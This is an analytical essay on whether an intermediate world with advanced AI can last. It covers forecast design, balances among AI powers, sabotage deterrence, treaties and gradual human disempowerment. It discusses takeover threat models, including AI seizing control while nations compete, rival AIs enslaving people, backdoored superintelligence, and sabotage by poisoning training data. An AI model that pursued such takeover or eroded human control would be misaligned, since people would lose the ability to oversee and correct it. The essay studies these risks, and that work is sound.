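If the risk of an event is constant, a forecaster who gives it a 40% chance of happening within three months should give it 64% within six. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe a test of this in *Superforecasting* (2015), using the question of whether Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria would fall. Ordinary forecasters gave it 40% over three months and 41% over six. Superforecasters gave it 15% and 24%, while a constant risk would have made the second figure about 28%.

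The ordinary forecasters' answers imply that a regime that survived the first three months had less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three. They surely didn't believe that. More likely, they formed an impression of how shaky the regime was and gave nearly the same number whatever the period. The superforecasters did much better, but their answers still imply that the risk of collapse fell from 15% in the first three months to about 11% in the next three.

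The same habit could explain some of the fall in yearly risk after 2050 in the 2022 tournament, and it would make the middle seem more durable than the forecasters think it is. But forecasting three months in Syria has little in common with forecasting fifty years of AI, and no published experiment seems to have tested for this habit over decades or centuries.

Asking one person about several dates helps, but it doesn't prevent every mistake. In 2023, AI Impacts discarded 555 answers from 206 participants, about 3% of all answers, because they gave lower probabilities for later dates. If a milestone stays reached, the probability of having reached it can't fall over time. This check doesn't detect answers in which the probabilities rise too little.

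### Better questions

The simplest improvement would be to ask the same people about several dates, with the same definitions throughout.

> For the end of each of the years 2035, 2050, 2100 and 2200, what is the probability that the world is in an existential catastrophe, in secure flourishing, or in neither?

Forecasters could then see the curve their answers imply and correct it if it looked wrong. Researchers could calculate each person's exit rates separately, which avoids comparing medians that may come from different people. Only the answers for 2035 could be scored reasonably soon. A panel of judges would also have to decide what counts as secure, which would be impossible after some catastrophes because no judges would be left.

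Event-anchored questions deal with the worlds that haven't met AGI.

> If a majority of a named panel agrees that AGI exists, what is the probability that the world is still intermediate 20 years later?

Christiano's list is an early example, since his ten years begin whenever powerful AI is built. AI Impacts also counts years from an event. In 2023 its median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after high-level machine intelligence, and 80% after thirty years. For AI vastly better than humans at all professions, the figures were 10% and 60%. So a question that covered only the first two years would miss most of what these researchers expected to happen.

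When a forecast is timed from an event, it can be hard to agree on when that event has happened. Researchers placed machines that can do every task and machines that can do every occupation 56 years apart, although the two sound like almost the same event. If the event never happens, the forecast can't be scored. Turning the forecast into a probability for a calendar year also requires a separate forecast of when the event will occur.

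Forecasts in the same list can have different time limits, which are easy to overlook. Christiano gave 22% to an AI takeover and 11% to most humans dying because of one, which seems to mean that half of takeovers kill most people. A reader noticed that only the 11% had a ten-year limit, so the share would be higher than half if some takeovers killed people later. Christiano told another reader that he thought nearly all of the probability of takeover fell within ten years of powerful AI, so the mismatch may not affect his figures much. He also warned that his numbers had about half a significant figure and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another.

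Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". This warning contains the right idea, that the loss would be permanent, but it is hard to use as a forecast because it has no number or date to score it against.

A separate question about reversibility would distinguish a passing dictatorship from a permanent one.

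> If, at the end of 2050, most of the world is ruled by a government that people cannot remove, what is the probability that such a government still rules it at the end of 2150?

The wording replaces permanence, which nobody can observe, with a century, which can be observed, though not within the forecasters' lifetimes. A shorter test would be easier to score but would include more temporary regimes. The one-year and three-month minimums that McCaslin and colleagues used suit early warnings, but even a century may be too short for an endpoint.

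Forecasters could also give the time of exit directly.

> By what years do you think there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the world will have left the middle? What is the chance that it never will?

Asking forecasters to name years recovers the years that a late snapshot hides, but in the AI Impacts surveys this format produced earlier dates than asking about fixed years. It would be wise to give half of the forecasters fixed years instead. A gradual loss of control may have no particular year of exit, so judges might have to accept a range. "Never" should also be recorded as a separate answer, because the main purpose of the question is to find out who thinks the middle is permanent. AI Impacts converted "never" to a number, which would not work here. In 2022 it used the largest number that anyone else had given, and in 2023 it used 100 million years.

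The last kind of question has no time limit.

> What is the probability that the world ever enters an existential catastrophe, and what is the probability that it never leaves the middle?

A reader of Christiano's post gave a good illustration of what such a question adds. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had put the chance of AI doom at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at no less than 9%. The reader's own figures were 60% and 10%. On extinction by 2050 the two men hardly differ, but one thinks that the danger will be mostly over by then and the other that most of it lies ahead. (Part of the gap may concern dooms in which people survive, since the reader counted those as well.)

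Christiano's own answers also changed with the time limit. If nobody tried to avoid an AI takeover, he gave a 50% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over. If that lack of effort continued indefinitely, he thought the chance of an eventual takeover might be 80% or 90%.

Nobody can confirm that something will never happen, so a question about whether it will ever happen can't resolve to "no". Researchers can look for earlier events that should change people's answers. McCaslin and colleagues tried this for extinction by 2100. They interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI and existential risk, about which events would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecasts. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times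 as informative as popular questions from forecasting sites.

The same method could work for intermediate worlds. Interviewers could ask what would have to happen by 2030 for someone to think such a world more likely to be permanent, then write questions about those events. This would take a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that their sample was small, and even their most informative question, about an AI disaster with many deaths and an ineffective response, had only about 6% of the maximum value. A superforecaster who learned the answer in 2050 would, on average, still have most of their uncertainty about 2100.

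## Can a balance among several AI powers last?

Since forecasts for fixed dates can't settle whether the middle lasts, we need to look at how particular intermediate worlds might end. A multipolar world could end because somebody wins. The argument that somebody eventually will has three premises:

1. Advanced AI widens the gap in power between the leader and everyone else.
2. The gap can become wide enough to be a decisive strategic advantage.
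3. Whoever has such an advantage will use it to make their position permanent.

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* applies this argument to nations. Its author thinks one country might become able to disable all the others' armed forces, including their nuclear weapons, with little retaliation. He finds it implausible that several groups could each hold such an advantage at different times without any of them using it to entrench itself.

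*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) puts forward the broader "singleton hypothesis" that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom thinks this is more likely true than not. A decisive technological lead is one route, but he also points to a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. Better surveillance and lie detection could help a single authority form, while cryptography could hinder it. The historical trend is fairly weak evidence, because it hasn't yet produced an authority that the strongest states have to obey.

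Bostrom's hypothesis has no date, so a balance could last several centuries without contradicting it. But he thinks a singleton might be perpetually stable, because it could use surveillance and mind control to prevent challengers from emerging. If so, the world can move from a balance to a singleton but not back, and any constant yearly chance of that move, however small, makes a singleton certain eventually.

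### Where do 17%, 25% and 58% come from?

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* puts the probability of a unipolar world at about 17%, a multipolar world at 25% and existential catastrophe at 58%. The author first forecasts what the leading AI project will attempt, then estimates how often each attempt avoids catastrophe.

| What the leading project attempts | Chance of the attempt | Chance it avoids catastrophe | Attempted, no catastrophe | Attempted, catastrophe |
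|---|---|---|---|---|
| A unipolar world | 67% | 25% | 17% | 50% |
| A multipolar world | 33% | 75% | 25% | 8% |

Most of the 58% comes from bids for dominance, which the author expects to involve cutting corners on safety. The winner that ends the balance could be an AI rather than a country. When a reader objected that the post seemed to assume a nation would win, the author replied that he thought the most likely outcome was AI taking over while nations competed or failed to coordinate.

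The table omits the possibility that a bid for dominance fails and leaves a balance of power. This happens in one of the post's own stories, where rivals discover a secret project and force its owner to join a multinational one. If one in five bids ended this way, the multipolar share would rise from 25% to 38%.

In the post, a world counts as multipolar if no nation gains a decisive strategic advantage before the end of the century. A balance could meet this definition without being permanent. The author gives even odds that the world settles into one of his three outcomes by the end of 2031. A balance that began then and had a 1% chance of ending each year would have a 50% chance of lasting until the end of 2100. Even if it did, it would be expected to end about a century after that.

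The 25% also leaves out some balances that might exist in 2040, because the author expects a moratorium or a sabotage standoff to last a few decades at most. He doesn't explain this limit, but it means his probability of a multipolar world at a nearby date could be much higher than 25%.

### Would the leader keep pulling ahead?

In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues call the belief in a decisive winner the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect AI to take over most AI research. Each improvement in AI would then speed up the next, and even a small lead would become insurmountable.

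*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI that does research at about 100 times human speed. Even if the copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

Suppose the leader gets this tenfold speed-up six months before its rival. In those six months, it makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace. If the rival then gets the same speed-up and follows the same path, it will reach the leader's present position in six months, so it is no further behind in time even though the gap in capability has grown tenfold. The rival would fall further behind in time only if the leader slowed it down, had more computing power, or had some other advantage.

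The premise that AI widens gaps is therefore plausible if progress speeds up, but the leader may have only six months to exploit the wider gap. If progress later slows, the gap in capability shrinks again.

Rivals can also catch up by stealing or copying. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that China might stay close by stealing the files that make up American AI models, even well into a period of rapid improvement. But China has fewer advanced chips, so it might remain weaker even with identical models.

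We have limited knowledge of the current gap. Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025) reported two critics' view that the United States and China were probably only months apart in AI capability. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model in January 2025. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold notes that R1 cost considerably less to develop than leading American models, partly thanks to better algorithms, and that it surprised senior officials in Washington. So a rival with less computing power could come close to the leader, and governments could misjudge how close it was.

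We can infer very little about 2050 or 2100 from a gap of a few months in 2025, because we would expect that gap whether or not automated research later makes the leader unbeatable. The gap also depends on chip exports, the theft of secrets and how much companies publish, all of which governments could change within a few years.

The country with the best AI might not gain the most power from it either. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) compares the competition to a marathon in which countries accumulate the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that was slower to develop advanced AI could later overtake one that handled those problems badly. This is an argument about how the competition might develop and does not measure its current state.

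### Could the leader disarm everyone else?

A country with far better AI than its rivals could still be unable to tell them what to do. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", where a state can subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", where its adversaries' nuclear weapons no longer protect them. A cyberweapon that destroyed a country's power grid might bring only subnuclear dominance. To gain a strategic monopoly, the leading state would need something like sensors that reveal every submarine, a way to find every mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence that stops any remaining missiles.

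Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could do this before its rivals noticed and intervened. States can keep nuclear command systems off outside networks. Tiny drones might block many missile launchers but perhaps not all, and dozens of surviving warheads would be a strong reason not to attack. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, also sees a great deal of hype in claims that military AI will transform deterrence.

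These are good reasons to think that a small lead wouldn't be enough, but weaker reasons to expect nuclear deterrence to last indefinitely. Air-gapped computers and hidden submarines protect a country from the attacks people can currently imagine, and the leader would use AI to look for new ones. If the leader had a 1% chance each year of finding one that worked, deterrence would have about a 48% chance of lasting from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100.

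Even a false belief that the leader was about to take over could end the balance. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points out that many powers already have weapons that could destroy civilisation, and that the mere prospect of one project taking over might lead them to attack first.

### Would the winner use its advantage?

Bostrom notes that a leader could use its technological superiority to stop others from catching up, particularly in areas that matter for its security. Even a country with no wish to rule the world might consider it reckless to pass up a chance to prevent its enemies from ever threatening it again.

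Delaney gives some reasons why the leader might hold back. With a decisive advantage, it would almost certainly win a confrontation, but it could still suffer serious losses. The fight could destroy trade, divert resources from a booming economy, or destroy a few of the leader's cities if some of its rival's nuclear weapons survived. The leader could also promise in advance not to overthrow foreign governments, and build this rule into its AI systems. But any country would find it hard to bind itself to a promise that nobody could later punish it for breaking.

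Restraint also has to last as long as the advantage does. If five successive governments held a decisive advantage and each had an 80% chance of leaving it unused, the chance that none of them used it would be only 33%. The holder might also not be a government. Amadori and colleagues warn that someone who controlled a superintelligence, perhaps through a hidden backdoor, could seize power from the state that built it.

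Restraint could last if the leader gave its advantage away. In one story in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a country's government uses superintelligence to give all humans a roughly equal say in the future. That would remove the temptation for later governments to abandon restraint, but the first government would have to give up more power than any government has ever had.

### Competition among AI systems

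The balance might be among AI systems rather than countries. In the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) considers a world run by several very powerful AIs with different goals, none of which can destroy or control the others. Wu says such situations will be stable for a significant time, but doesn't claim that any will last forever.

Wu mainly gives reasons why one AI might not win. Progress might be slow enough for others to catch up, or the leader might run into diminishing returns. Some competitors might work in secret, so the leader wouldn't know whom to stop. Turning a discovery into power also takes time. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945. During such a delay, rivals can use the same science, and they only need to find a way to resist the leader, which usually takes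 less time than finding a way to dominate everyone.

The dissertation also argues that physical limits would slow a leading AI down. Wu estimates that in 2016 the Go-playing program AlphaGo used more than 164,000 watts, compared with about 20 for a human player. High energy costs would slow the leader's rivals too, though, and might hurt the poorest most. Wu also suggests that a small team or even an individual might be able to build a powerful AI, but that fits a world where AI is cheap.

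Wu makes a reasonable case that a single winner isn't inevitable. The claim of long stability has less support, because Wu states it to clarify which situations the dissertation covers and doesn't derive it from the arguments. The advantage that resisting has over dominating could delay the end of a multipolar world, but it would have to persist through every new technology to prevent that end forever.

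A lasting balance among AIs also needn't be good for people. In Wu's worst case, AIs first enslave humans and later don't care whether humans die out. Several powers would still be competing at that point, but the world would no longer be intermediate.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If countries can't rely on a rival's restraint, they may try to stop the rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version of this strategy "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

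In this deterrence scenario, states fear that a rival's superintelligence would be dangerous whether or not the rival could control it. If the rival kept control, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, the AI might. Other states therefore spy on the project. If they think it is getting too close, they secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that doesn't work, they move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, then to missiles, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. The rival knows this in advance, so it doesn't try to build superintelligence.

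The threat works best while AI needs huge, visible buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues say that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, with plenty of opportunities for sabotage during construction. They want data centres to be far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and want states to agree not to fortify them.

They write that the standoff is "not meant to persist for decades", and they hope it will lead to inspections and eventually to slow, jointly supervised development of superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise hope that deterrence will hold for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify.

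Delaney estimates the chance that such a standoff happens at all. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60% chance that China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months and, if it does, a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* also gives 25% for a multipolar world, but the match is a coincidence, because Delaney's figure requires a delay of only six months and doesn't require the balance to survive for the rest of the century.

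### Would states know when to strike?

Governments would have serious trouble detecting how close a rival is to superintelligence. A government might see a rival buying chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. It might also count the rival's chips correctly but miss a better algorithm. AI Frontiers argues that this uncertainty could cause a war even if nobody wanted one. If each side thinks the other will attack as soon as it looks close to superintelligence, each has a reason to attack first.

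It is also hard to say what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a red line at fully automated AI research. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, objects that AI already helps researchers and will gradually help them more, so there may be no obvious moment when a project crosses the line. Once research is fully automated, there may also be too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years between automated research and superintelligence, and that vague threats can still work. For example, the United States has never specified which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, and no cyberattack has taken down its power grid.

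Vague threats may work well to deter things that countries rarely want to do. But every government and company wants better AI models, and a rival could keep making improvements that were each too small to justify an attack. Delaney suggests that small acts of sabotage could show where the limit is before anyone resorts to missiles, which seems more promising than relying on vague threats alone.

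### Would sabotage be enough?

Even a well-timed attack may only delay a project. MIRI points out that developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy, and that the Stuxnet worm, a cyberweapon used against Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In exercises where people played governments, the two sides often sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly. MIRI's author had not yet seen an exercise in which sabotage stopped AI development.

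*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) objects that a state that gave up its AI programme would lose about as much as one whose programme was sabotaged. If so, it might as well carry on until somebody stops it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would still be useful if it made rivals avoid the most dangerous methods or spend money on protection instead of research.

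Better security could also upset the balance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile attack, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable. To avoid this, states would have to leave their most valuable technology partly open to foreign spies. That might also help the balance by letting rivals copy the technology and stay close behind. But its owners would have a strong reason to improve their security every year.

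The standoff would be even harder to maintain over several decades. If people found ways to train advanced AI with far less computing power, there might be no large data centers to watch or attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could help in that case, but nobody has yet built any that rival states trust.

Other proposals rely less on attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States become more resilient instead of racing for a permanent first-mover advantage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. If countries could absorb the shock of a rival reaching AGI or superintelligence first, a lead would be worth less and they would have less reason to start a war over it. But their resilience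 would have to keep up with the leader's AI, which becomes harder if the gap in capability grows.

### Does a treaty preserve the balance or end it?

A treaty could replace spying with inspections. Each state might let AI systems inspect its data centres and report only whether anyone was building a forbidden model there. Delaney thinks a lasting standoff depends on something like this, because a country that can't tell whether its rival is cheating will be tempted to cheat first.

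Powers that agree only to inspections remain separate and can usually withdraw. Hendrycks and colleagues cite as models the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights. The United States withdrew from the first in 2002 and the second in 2020, and Russia left Open Skies in 2021. Two treaties are too few to estimate how often powers would leave AI agreements, but they show that even a treaty that works for decades depends on governments continuing to want it.

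A treaty that nobody could leave would last longer, but might do so by creating a singleton. Bostrom's definition requires an authority that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control major features of its territory, such as taxation. A democratic world republic could qualify, and so could a shared moral code without a central government, if everyone followed the code and it coordinated the whole world.

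*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* has two stories of how this could happen. In one, the nuclear powers move all frontier AI development into a single data-centre complex and build a superintelligence that serves all their governments. The post calls this multipolar because no one country dominates. Bostrom would probably call it a singleton because the joint superintelligence would have the final say.

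The other story is less clear. Countries keep each other in check by threatening sabotage until they sign a treaty. Superintelligent AIs then enforce the treaty so that no nation can ever take over a large part of the others. Each country might keep its own taxes, laws and borders, but Bostrom allows for a singleton that guarantees security and otherwise hardly interferes. If the enforcers could overrule any country on security, this world would have several governments but one highest authority.

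So some of the 25% probability that the post gives to multipolar worlds may support the singleton hypothesis. The two sources disagree less about the future than their labels suggest, because the post's labels depend on whether one nation dominates, while Bostrom's singleton can be any single entity that does.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests a way to make commitments without a central enforcer. Each AI agent could read the other's code, check how the other would respond to an offer, and cooperate only if the other would keep its side of the bargain. This could make a treaty much easier to trust if each country could be sure that it was reading the code its rival was running, and that the rival couldn't replace that code later.

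If the powers merged, the world would no longer be multipolar, but it might still be intermediate. A superintelligence that served the governments of the nine nuclear-armed states could keep the peace among them while most countries had no say in what it did. Such a partially aligned world under a single authority might be much harder to leave than the balance it replaced.

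## Can people keep control while AI spreads gradually?

A muddled world could also end without anybody winning. Even without a decisive event, people might lose their influence a little at a time until they could not get it back. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI system tries to seize power. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main case for expecting otherwise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect it to spread over decades, with people and organisations in control.

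### Why do economies, cultures and states serve people?

Anyone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee, although the farmers, drivers and baristas who supply it mostly work for their own benefit. Kulveit and colleagues use this example to show how an economy can serve people without anyone directing it to. Consumers get coffee because they have money, and most of them have money because they can do useful work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century.

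People also steer the economy deliberately, by striking, boycotting companies or voting for regulation. But Kulveit and colleagues think this matters less than the economy's dependence on human work. People can easily overlook how much this dependence protects them, because every society so far has had it.

Governments also depend on workers to pay taxes, officials to carry out decisions and soldiers to obey orders. Even a dictator has to be careful about harming his soldiers' families. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence helped bring about public education and wider political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, for example, autocratic governments needed educated citizens, and both countries became democracies after about two generations.

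Culture depends on people too. An idea that ruined every community that adopted it would eventually die out, because no communities would be left to spread it. If AI systems could write, recommend and pass on ideas among themselves, such an idea could keep spreading. Kulveit and colleagues see an early, mostly harmless example in "Sydney", a volatile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts ended up in training data, and models from other companies could later adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

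AI could remove this dependence without anyone intending it, because each firm, government and reader has reasons to use AI. A company that insists on human oversight may lose customers to one that doesn't. Students may avoid training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes that outcome more likely.

### How does the loss spread?

If AI took most people's jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that this would only move the problem. Citizens who used to fund the government would now live on its payments, so the government would have power over them instead of the other way round. AI companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and on winning over the public.

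Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich. But they illustrate the argument better than poor countries would, because their governments can keep citizens comfortable while giving them little say in how they are governed.

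Norway is a counterexample. It was a democracy for decades before it found oil, and it has remained one. Perhaps good institutions can outlast the state's dependence on its citizens, which helped to create them. But the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a government needed nobody.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the loss of control starts with culture. People's values shape their politics, politics shapes the regulation of the economy, and weak regulation speeds up the adoption of AI, which then changes culture further. Its evidence is that social media algorithms have radicalised political debate and weakened trust in institutions within about a decade. Even if that is right, it shows only that the first step in the loop can happen. Governments have also begun to respond to social media. Australia,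 for example, now bars children under 16 from holding accounts on the major platforms.

### When would it become irreversible?

Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss "effectively irreversible", but they don't say exactly when it would become so. They list the tipping points among the open research questions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* gives a useful test: people must have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it.

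On this test, losing most jobs to AI wouldn't be enough. People without work could still vote, protest and, as a last resort, rebel, and soldiers could still refuse to fire on them. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the most likely point of no return comes when a state no longer needs people to enforce its decisions. A government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could predict unrest and prevent it. People might also come to rely on AI so heavily for food and electricity that they couldn't switch it off without many of them dying.

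An observer might not notice anything unusual at that point. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder path, "relative disempowerment", in which economies grow, crime falls and public services improve while people's influence shrinks. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario like this set around 2049. Elections still take place, but the winners approve whatever AI systems recommend, and governments are too busy with emergencies to deal with a slow loss of control. In a forecast for a fixed date, this world would count as intermediate even if people had already permanently lost control.

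Wages could be misleading too. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which AI takes over all tasks within a fixed period. In the model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so a survey taken near the peak would show workers better paid than ever.

Other accounts have endings that would be easier to see. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart that leads from capable AI to widespread use, then to lost jobs, and finally to people who can't afford basic necessities. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes small disruptions that build up until society crosses a critical threshold, after which a single shock can cause collapse. Such a world would seem to end suddenly even though it had been weakening for years.

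*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people decline. AI companies need chip factories, power stations, investors and customers. If society weakened enough to disrupt these, AI progress might stall and people might have a chance to recover. The objection is weaker for the milder path, where the economy thrives throughout, or if AI systems could by then run the factories themselves.

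### How quickly do people adopt AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish several steps that are easy to confuse. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. People then have to learn to use the products, and organisations and laws have to change to make the most of them. Each step has its own speed limit, and the last is often the slowest because many people have to agree. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

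The evidence doesn't clearly show how quickly people are adopting AI. Advocates of the "rapid diffusion" view often mention that ChatGPT reached 100 million users about two months after its launch. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of these users were just curious, and that a year later the number had apparently only doubled. They also report that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% to 12%.

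The number of users is a poor measure of how much work AI does, because a person who tries AI once counts as a user. Narayanan's World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, report that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are from 2025 or earlier, when the products were weaker than they are now.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the usual argument against slow spread. A much more capable system could learn on the job and adapt to the organisation it joined, as a new employee does, so a company wouldn't have to reorganise before using it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the obstacles are outside the AI system. A brilliant AI doctor would still need a regulator's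 approval, and a hospital would still want to know who was liable for the AI's mistakes.

Today's adoption figures can't settle this argument, because a slow start is consistent with a huge change later. Electricity produced no measurable productivity gains for decades after its introduction, and then transformed industry.

Slow adoption is also compatible with gradual disempowerment. It is a good reason to expect the intermediate period to last longer, because people can't lose influence to AI systems that aren't being used. But if AI eventually did nearly all the work, governments would need people just as little whether adoption had taken ten years or sixty.

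### Is "normal technology" a claim about all time?

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world where AI is far more advanced than it is today but people still control it. They say they do not know what comes afterwards. They compare their position to that of someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but couldn't have predicted computers.

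People who expect AI to spread gradually say 2027 will look much like 2025 when supporters of faster timelines ask them about it. Asked about 2035 or 2045, they decline to give a scenario because they don't think such forecasting is meaningful. They also call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", since it depends partly on what people decide to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is therefore about the coming decades. Both Ruth, who thinks the middle is permanent, and Daniel, who thinks it will probably end within a century, could accept most of it. It doesn't support the sceptics' median date of 2450 for the displacement of humans, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't forecast nearly that far ahead.

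Narayanan and Kapoor think superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and this claim isn't tied to a date. If they are right, some of the ways an intermediate AI world might end are permanently ruled out. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only machines that do most jobs better or more cheaply than people, not superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

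Kulveit and colleagues don't give a date for disempowerment either, but they quote one from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In 2024, he estimated a 50% chance that people would go extinct by gradually handing control to AGI, in addition to the risk from other dangers. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. That is about 4 percentage points a year during the 2030s, so a gradual handover need not be slow. On this timetable, most people could still be alive in 2040 but no longer control the world.

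### Would ownership and law protect people?

People who lost their jobs to AI could still own the companies that used it, directly or through pension funds. Shareholders today often have little idea what their companies are doing but still receive the profits. If this continued, people could live well on profits from AI systems they didn't understand.

The difficulty is keeping up with the rest of the economy. Suppose a pension fund grows by 5% a year while the economy grows by 10%. After thirty years, the fund is more than four times as large, but its share of the economy has fallen by about three quarters. Its members are much richer but have much less influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues mention a historical parallel, the English landowners who lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position.

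A fund that owned part of every company would avoid this, because it would grow as fast as the companies did. But the fastest-growing ones might not sell shares to the public, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems might in effect own themselves. The parallel with the landowners is also imperfect, because other people gained the power they lost, whereas AI could leave people as a whole with less.

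Ownership depends on a state that enforces it. A large majority of voters can change the law as long as elections count and officials obey the result, and they would presumably do so if conditions became obviously terrible. This protects strongly against sudden impoverishment but less well against the milder path, because voters who are getting richer every year may see nothing to correct. *Position* concludes that governments should start taxing AI early, while they still have a reason to look after their citizens. An early law could be repealed later, but citizens would have an established right to defend.

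### Would obedient AI be enough?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that culture could become more dangerous once it no longer has to keep people economically productive. But it argues that the paths to disempowerment still depend on AI being misaligned, and that they are much less worrying than AI systems that seek power. If everyone had a capable and honest AI adviser, people would presumably hear about the danger in time to act.

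David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, disagrees. In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that people could lose control even if every AI system faithfully followed its operator's goals. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* similarly assumes that people know how to build powerful AI that they can shut down, and that AI systems roughly do what their users want. It still finds ways for people to lose power permanently.

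An adviser can tell people about a trap without getting them out of it. Suppose an AI system tells the partners of a law firm that their profession would be better off if every firm kept human lawyers in charge. The partners might agree and still hand control to AI, because a firm that kept its lawyers in charge while others didn't would lose clients. Narayanan and Kapoor describe something similar already happening in legal services and scientific research, where they say competition is so strong that AI's productivity gains turn into arms races that don't ultimately benefit society.

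AI might also help people cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues recommend AI delegates that argue for each person's interests, along with better tools for forecasting and bargaining. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, by one of Kulveit's co-authors, argues that such delegates would help somewhat, but that people also need institutions designed to protect their agency. It adds that purely economic solutions ignore where people's preferences come from. A delegate that faithfully pursued your wishes would do little to protect you if AI-made culture had already changed them. The Knight First Amendment Institute similarly writes that AI agents in democracies "may be cure as well as cause", and warns against depending on them.

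Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about control. They think people can control AI without first aligning it or making a scientific breakthrough. They see many opportunities for companies, courts and regulators to intervene, because they think harm comes from using AI rather than developing it.

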